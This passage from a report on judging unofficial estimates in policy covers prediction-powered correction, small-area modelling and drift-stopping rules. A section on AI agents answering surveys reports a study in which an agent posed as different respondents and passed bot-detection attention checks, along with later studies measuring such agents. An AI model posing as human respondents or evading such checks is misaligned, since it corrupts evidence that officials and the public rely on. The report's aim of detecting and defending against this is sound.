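The European Code does not bind policy teams, suppliers or chatbots, which produce most of the estimates that mislead officials. The European Union expects its institutions to consult Eurostat on methods and data quality when they develop new statistics, but this only obliges them to ask for advice. A team may not regard its summary of a public consultation or its sentiment dashboard as a statistic, and so may not ask.

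Eurostat labels its index of job adverts as experimental even though it uses a large survey to interpret them, but a ministry can put a percentage from a few thousand posts into a minister's brief without any label. Schenk and Kern note that statistical offices face growing competition from producers whose figures are newer or faster, sometimes because those producers are less bound by quality principles. A minister under pressure may prefer such figures for their speed, even when it comes from looser standards that make them less reliable.

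In some countries, oversight reaches beyond statistical offices. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Think TQV* describes a UK code built on trustworthiness, quality and value, which the regulator refreshed in 2025. It also describes interventions against misleading uses of statistics. An intervention can correct a minister's public claim, but nobody outside government is likely to notice a bad estimate in a private brief. In the United States, the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) describes an ethics framework for every federal agency that handles data. Such principles can discourage misuse, but an official can't use them to decide whether an error of seven points is acceptable.

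The OECD wants statistical offices to help set standards for non-official data that governments use in public decisions. The offices have the expertise, but if one had to rule on whether a campaign's 10,000 letters counted as evidence about an abortion law, either side could accuse it of taking part in politics. That would damage trust in its unemployment figures too. It would be safer for the office to write the general standard and let each department apply it and publish the result.

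Such a standard would need to state clearly when it applies, because officials form impressions of public opinion all the time and can't document every one. A reasonable rule would cover any percentage or ranking that a department cites in advice to ministers or in a published decision. A team that uses a chatbot to think of questions for a focus group would not have to file anything.

### Decisions that can't wait

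The usual objection to these standards is that meeting them takes too long. A minister responding to a flood or an energy shortage this week can't wait for peer review, and an imperfect estimate may prevent harm that a perfect one would arrive too late to stop. Slow official figures have real drawbacks, as the EU accepted when it changed the law. The regulation's preamble cites the pandemic and the energy crisis as reasons for faster and more detailed statistics.

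Eurostat may now take urgent statistical action in a crisis, using new data sources if necessary, but only after the EU has activated an emergency mechanism and only if the regular statistical programme can't meet the need. A committee of Europe's statistical offices must first examine the plan, and member states can choose whether to take part. This process may produce useful figures during a long crisis, but it is too slow for a city council that has to vote within days.

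Some of the standards' demands take months to meet, such as building a comparable series or testing a model against several years of benchmarks. Others only require people to write down what they already know. An analyst can tell the council in an hour where the posts came from, which search terms the team used, who is likely to be missing and whether anyone has compared the method with a poll. If the analyst can't answer those questions, that is important for the council to know before it votes.

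Agencies can also do much of the slow work before an emergency, which matters because the algorithm framework counts development time as part of timeliness. A government that expects to need a rapid poverty estimate can obtain the data, agree on the rules and test the model in advance. During the crisis, it would then need only fresh data and a quick check against a small survey.

If even that is impossible, officials may still have to act on a weak figure. They can limit the damage by choosing a step they can reverse, recording that the estimate was untested and setting a date to review it. They should also look for an older official figure before assuming a faster one is better, since the older figures were the better guide for flu.

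### What to ask for before using an estimate

A supplier or policy team should be able to provide the following items for any estimate that will influence a decision. Each item follows from a principle in one of the frameworks, though the principle of integrity must be read more broadly than usual to cover fake submissions.

| Documentation | Principle |
|---|---|
| The population the estimate describes, the decision it is meant to inform and the reason for thinking that the trace measures the right thing | Relevance (European Code) |
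| The source, dates, search terms and filters, the number of people as well as records, and the groups most likely to be missing | Sound methodology (European Code) |
| The error against a benchmark that played no part in building the method, or a plain statement that no benchmark exists | Accuracy and reliability (European Code) |
| Separate errors for the groups that the decision would affect most | Fairness (UNECE's responsible AI framework) |
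| The cost and error of a simpler alternative, such as the latest poll on a similar question | Cost-effectiveness (algorithm framework) |
| The inputs that influence the estimate most, and what happens when analysts remove or shuffle them | Explainability (algorithm framework) |
| The saved data, code, prompts and model version, with the result of at least one other reasonable method | Reproducibility (algorithm framework) |
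| A dated log of changes to the platform, model and formula, and a rule for revising earlier figures | Coherence and comparability; appropriate statistical procedures (European Code) |
| The number of submissions removed, the reasons, and the number of undetected fakes that would reverse the result | Integrity (US framework) |
| The legal basis for using personal data, and whether anyone could use the results to single people out | Confidentiality and data protection (European Code) |
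| The names of those who paid for the estimate, chose the method and could change the result before release | Professional independence; impartiality and objectivity (European Code) |
| A label beside the figure itself if it is experimental or comes from simulated respondents | Accessibility and clarity (European Code) |

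## Correcting estimates with a reliable sample

An agency that knows how far an estimate is from a benchmark can correct the estimate as well as report the error. It can use digital traces to produce fast, locally detailed estimates, and a small probability sample to measure the size and direction of their error. The combined flu model used official figures in a similar way and had about half the error of Flu Trends alone.

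### Measuring the error and removing it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for correcting an average:

corrected estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (true answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the city planning a road charge has a file on all 600,000 of its adults, with each person's age, district and car ownership, and the tone of recent posts from that district. A model uses the file to predict how likely each adult is to support the charge, and the predictions average 62%. The city then asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults whether they support it. The predictions for them average 61%, but only 52% say yes, so the predictions are nine points too high on average. The corrected estimate is 62% minus nine points, or 53%.

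The survey alone would have given 52%. The combined estimate is one point higher because, according to the file, the sample happened to include slightly fewer likely supporters than the city as a whole. Adjusting for this difference with the model's predictions reduces the sample's random error, while the survey answers remove the model's bias.

The standard error is:

standard error = √(s²/n + v²/N)

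Here s is the standard deviation of the residuals, the differences between true answers and predictions, and n is the number of people in the sample. The spread of the predictions is v, and N is the number of people in the file. If s is 0.45, the first term is 0.2025/1,000. The second is tiny because N is so large. The standard error is therefore 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 2.8 points either way. How much the predictions help depends on s:

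| Spread of residuals (s) | Margin of error (percentage points) | Size of ordinary survey with the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (predictions add nothing) | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.48 | 3.0 | 1,080 |
| 0.45 | 2.8 | 1,230 |
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 2,770 |

In practice the gain is usually small. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one about opinions and one about health. The answers were predicted from characteristics that the census bureau also records, such as age, education and income. Conventional machine learning improved the precision of averages as much as adding 7–12% more respondents would. The best language model added less than 3%. Some health questions gained more than 30%, but most social and political attitudes gained little, because people of the same age and income disagree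 about politics. For a road charge, 0.48 is therefore a more realistic spread than 0.45.

Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers. An agency can use simulated answers this way without assuming they are accurate, because it can measure their error with the survey.

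Bad predictions can still make the estimate less precise by adding noise. If the road-charge predictions varied widely from person to person but had no relation to real opinions, the margin of error could rise from 3.1 to 3.6 points. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes refinements that guard against this.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses to estimate an average is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976. Statistical offices can therefore draw on decades of work about how to choose the sample and check the result.

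### When the correction fails

The correction works only if the model's errors in the sample match its errors in the target population. Suppose the city saves money by surveying 1,000 people who post about local affairs. These people make up a fifth of adults, and the model overestimates their support by only one point because it learned largely from posts. It overestimates everyone else's support by 11 points, so its overall error is nine points (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 11). Based on the survey, the city would subtract one point from the model's 62% estimate and report 61%, with a margin of error of about three points, when true support is 53%.

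A random sample has a milder version of this problem, because some of the people invited don't reply. Wei and Zhu warn that the method does not correct for this by itself. Opponents of the charge might refuse because they distrust the city, for example. When people refuse for reasons related to their answers, every method in the comparison by Song and colleagues gives a biased result, including an ordinary survey analysis that uses no predictions. The city can reduce the risk by sending reminders, offering payment and visiting a random subset of the people who did not reply.

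The sample must also be recent. If the model's error falls from nine points to four and the city keeps subtracting nine, the corrected estimate will be five points too low. An old correction can be worse than none if the error has changed direction.

The file and the survey need the same inputs, measured in the same way. Suppose the file takes car ownership from registration records, while the survey asks whether people have use of a car. Someone with a company car would be recorded as having no car in the file but as having one in the survey, so the two sets of predictions would no longer be comparable. A model that needs a person's own posts also wouldn't work, because it can't make predictions for residents who have never posted.

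Analysts should not train the model on the answers they use to correct it. The model would fit those answers unusually well, so its errors would look smaller than they are. In a test on housing data, Song and colleagues found that reusing answers in this way made margins of error too narrow. If the city has only one survey, it can split the respondents into groups and predict each group's answers with a model trained on the other groups.

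### Correcting counts of themes and crimes

When software sorts documents, the "true answer" can be an expert's judgement about a document instead of a survey response. Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, applied this idea to Swedish hate crime statistics. Police officers file about 1.5 million reports a year and mark those they think have a hate motive. In 2022 they marked about 4,800, and experts confirmed 56% of them, or roughly 2,700. Nobody knew how many of the unmarked reports were also hate crimes. If only one in 1,000 were, that would add nearly 1,500 cases.

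Experts who read 1,000 unmarked reports at random would then expect to find just one. The researchers instead trained a language-processing model to score every report, and one of their methods samples reports in proportion to their scores. Analysts know each report's chance of selection, so they can correct the imbalance by counting a report half as much if it was twice as likely to be selected. This gives an unbiased estimate of the total even if the scores are poor, though better scores make the estimate more precise.

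Officials could correct theme counts from a consultation in the same way. Suppose a tool finds concern about cost in 30% of all responses. Officials label a random sample of 400 responses without seeing the tool's labels, and find the concern in 27% of them, while the tool found it in 31%. The tool's figure for the sample was 4 percentage points too high, so the corrected figure for all responses is 26%. This corrects for the tool's errors in reading responses, but not for bias in who responded. Similarly, the Swedish method can't count hate crimes that victims never reported.

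### Estimates for small areas

A sample that is large enough for a city may be too small for its districts. If the city has 40 districts and surveys 1,000 people, it gets about 25 answers from each, with a margin of error of some 20 points. Multilevel regression with poststratification, a technique that pollsters use for local estimates, makes more of these answers:

1. Interviewers ask people whether they support the charge and record their age, sex, education and district.
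2. Analysts divide the population into cells, one for each combination of these characteristics, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree who live near the harbour.
3. A multilevel regression estimates support in every cell by combining the answers from that cell with those from similar people and places.
4. Analysts multiply each cell's estimate by the number of people the census counts in it, add up the results for each district and divide by the district's population. This last step is poststratification.

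The third step keeps a few answers from having too much influence on a cell's estimate. Suppose four of the five respondents in a cell support the charge, while the estimate based on similar cells is 50%. The model might give the five answers a combined weight of one-fifth, for a final estimate of 56%. If the cell had 500 respondents and 80% of them supported the charge, the estimate would stay close to 80%.

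Digital traces can enter the regression as facts about a district, such as the number of complaints about traffic. The survey answers then determine how much weight each fact gets. If complaints have no relation to support for the charge, their weight will be close to zero. Because the model borrows information from similar districts, it can hide an unusual one. A district whose hospital staff drive to work at night might be strongly opposed, but the model would pull its estimate towards the average of districts with similar recorded characteristics.

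Poststratification corrects for groups being over- or underrepresented in a sample. According to 2021 figures that Dartmouth cites, fewer than half of Americans aged 65 or over used social media, compared with more than 80% of those under 50. Giving older users' answers extra weight corrects that imbalance, but not differences between users and non-users of the same age. The same kind of problem remained in the vaccine surveys after weighting.

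The remaining error can be large. Suppose, for example, that half of a city's adults are under 45, half of each age group drives into the centre, and drivers are three times as likely as others to respond.

| | Drivers' support | Non-drivers' support | True support | Support among respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 40% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 45 and over | 20% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| City, weighted by age | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40% |

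The estimate is ten points too low even though the age weights are correct, because drivers make up three-quarters of the respondents in each age group. Weighting by region as well would not help if the same imbalance existed in every region. The city could correct the estimate by splitting each cell into drivers and non-drivers, if it knew how many drivers lived in each one. It could not add a cell for people who are angry enough to respond, since no census counts them.

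### Deciding in advance when to stop

A corrected estimate can still drift, so the agency needs fresh surveys and a rule for using the results. Suppose the city surveys 500 new people every three months. It uses each survey to measure the model's error again and recalibrate the estimate, even if nothing looks wrong.

The city also needs to decide how large a change in that error should count as a warning. With a residual spread of 0.45, the measured error has a standard error of 1.4 points in the first survey of 1,000 and 2.0 points in a survey of 500. The difference between the two measurements has a standard error of about 2.5 points (√(1.4² + 2.0²)). If the city treats a change of five points or more as a warning, chance alone will trigger one in about 4% of checks, or roughly once in six years.

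The same threshold will often miss real drift. If the model's error shifted by five points, the alarm would go off only half the time. A shift of eight points would trigger it in nearly nine checks out of ten. A city that must reliably detect a five-point shift therefore needs larger surveys, because lowering the threshold alone would cause more false alarms.

A real change in opinion does not necessarily trigger the alarm. If support and the predictions both fall by ten points, the error stays the same.

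The threshold can miss small errors that always go the same way, so the city should also watch for repeated errors in the same direction. Flu Trends overestimated flu levels in 100 of 108 weeks, so it must have done so for at least 12 weeks in a row at some point. A rule requiring an investigation after eight consecutive overestimates would have prompted one.

The city should write down the consequences before it publishes the first estimate:

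| Check | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's error | More than five points in one survey | Add a warning to the estimate and repeat the survey |
| Repeat survey | The change persists | Withdraw the estimate and rebuild the model |
| Simple baseline, such as the last survey's result carried forward | Smaller average error than the corrected estimate over four surveys | Withdraw the estimate and use the baseline |
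| Access to traces | The platform changes or closes its data | Withdraw the estimate until a new survey has tested it |

For the baseline check, analysts have to record the estimate just before each survey, with the previous correction applied. Otherwise they would be testing the estimate against answers they had already used to adjust it.

Setting the numbers early matters more than their exact values. An official who likes the latest figure can usually find a reason to keep it, such as an unusual month or an unlucky sample, so someone outside the team that uses the estimate should apply the rule. The rule should also set a condition for bringing the estimate back, such as two successive surveys within the threshold. Statistical offices already accept that they must sometimes withdraw a figure, as the ONS did when the quality of its Labour Force Survey fell.

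### AI agents that answer surveys

All these methods treat the survey answers as true. If 5% of the city's 1,000 respondents were AI agents that opposed the charge, support in the sample would fall from 52% to 49.4%. The correction would grow from nine points to 11.6, and the estimate would fall by the full 2.6-point error, from 53% to 50.4%.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys, taking on a different identity for each one and remembering its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. So few could have been enough because the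 race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 respondents.

This shows what an agent could do but doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys. To save time, Westwood generated the answers for the main trials without entering them into a survey website, so those trials didn't test checks on how respondents type. A real attacker would also have to open accounts with a survey company and wait for invitations.

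Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) press the last point in *Reply to Westwood*. They argue that passing a single survey's checks is much easier than going undetected in a panel, because survey companies follow their members over time and look for suspicious accounts. They also object that researchers lump together people who get help from a chatbot, people who send an agent to one survey, and agents that operate in a panel on their own. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One author of the reply works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is only partly right. According to the draft of the study, the analysis code is public and only the scripts for submitting answers are not.

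A team led by Van der Stigchel reported signs of bots in one of its own Prolific datasets, based on unusual response times. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the team accepted that its evidence was insufficient but still warned of the risk.

The best independent measurements came in October 2026 from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people they met in person and on several AI agents. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often failed, then used them on respondents from seven online sources.

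| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 41.0% |

Each online sample had only 76 to 205 people, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. People can also fail the tests without being agents, for example by copying an answer from another window at home, which they would be less likely to try while sitting beside a researcher. If people online failed as often as people in person and the tests caught every agent, the share of agents would be about 4% on Prolific and 40% on MTurk.

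*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found far fewer AI agents. Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, its main test detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in 1% or less elsewhere. Even the MTurk cases looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. It concludes that the main problem is the varying quality of people's answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. The tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it.

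The two studies may differ because they measured different things. The first study's tests could catch people who relied on a chatbot, while the second looked for surveys that software had completed. Survey companies' own figures are even lower. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* puts fully autonomous agents at less than 0.1% of traffic at CloudResearch, which sells access to respondents. The choice of platform also matters, since both studies found far more suspect responses on MTurk than on any other platform.

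Even so, contamination can change a result. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents rated it 2.33 on average, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. The effect is probably largest for questions about AI, so answers to a question about a road charge might change less.

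Cost is part of what currently protects surveys from AI agents. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never detected, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not reassured by this, because the cost of running AI agents has been falling fast. Cost protects opinion polls even less, since someone who wants to influence a policy doesn't need to profit from the survey fee.

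Surveys that anyone can join through a shared link are much more exposed to fake responses than panels are. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that opened in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. An agency that used such a survey to correct estimates from contaminated digital traces would be relying on a benchmark that was also contaminated.

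### Choosing people by address, telephone or lot

The safest defence is to choose the respondents instead of letting them volunteer. Westwood considers open recruitment on websites the most vulnerable method and thinks that sampling by address or random telephone number is probably immune.

| Method | Relative cost | Exposure to AI agents | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel that people choose to join | Lowest | Varies widely between companies | Members choose themselves |
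| Letters to random addresses, with a code for replying online | Moderate | Low: each code works once | Many people ignore the letter |
| Calls to random telephone numbers | Moderate to high | Low: the caller chooses the number | Many people don't answer unknown callers |
| Face-to-face interviews at random addresses | High | Lowest | People may give answers that please the interviewer |
| Deliberative panel chosen by lot | Highest per person | Low if members meet in person | Few members, and they no longer think like people who did not attend |

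None of these methods stops a selected person from asking a chatbot what to answer, but each person can submit only one such reply, not thousands. If the city samples by address, it should print a different code in each letter and reject any reply without one. It should also keep the link off public websites.

Stricter identity checks could make online panels safer, but as with consultations, they may drive away people with reasons to avoid a register. Tchernichovski and Jacoby mention undocumented workers and political minorities, and warn that strict verification could bring back the sampling bias that online research had reduced. Sending letters to random addresses does not remove this concern, because it reveals where people live, but it does not require a face scan or a passport.

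Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the company's study, told Retraction Watch that going back to only in-person interviews would be "extremely regressive", because their participants are typically less diverse. That is a fair criticism of studies that recruit whoever is near a university, but it applies much less to surveys that send interviewers to random addresses across a city, which cost far more.

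With a residual spread of 0.45, a council would need about 310 completed interviews for a margin of error of five percentage points, or about 860 for three. If a quarter of the people invited reply, it would need to write to about 1,240 or 3,440 addresses. The smaller survey would be enough if the predictions put support near 80%, but not if they put it near 50%.

Organisers of a deliberative panel typically write to thousands of random addresses, then draw members by lot from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age and education. Since most people decline, the members may be more interested in politics than the general population. Even if everyone accepted, a panel of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten points. Each opinion is also expensive to collect, because organisers have to cover payments, travel, experts and several weekends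 of meetings.

In return, the council learns what panel members think after studying and discussing the issue. Suppose the corrected estimate shows 53% support for the road charge, but 70% of the panel supports it after studying the traffic data and the plans for new buses. The two figures don't contradict each other, because most residents have not studied the plans. The council could respond to the panel's result by explaining the bus plans better, but it should not use that result to recalibrate its estimate of current opinion.
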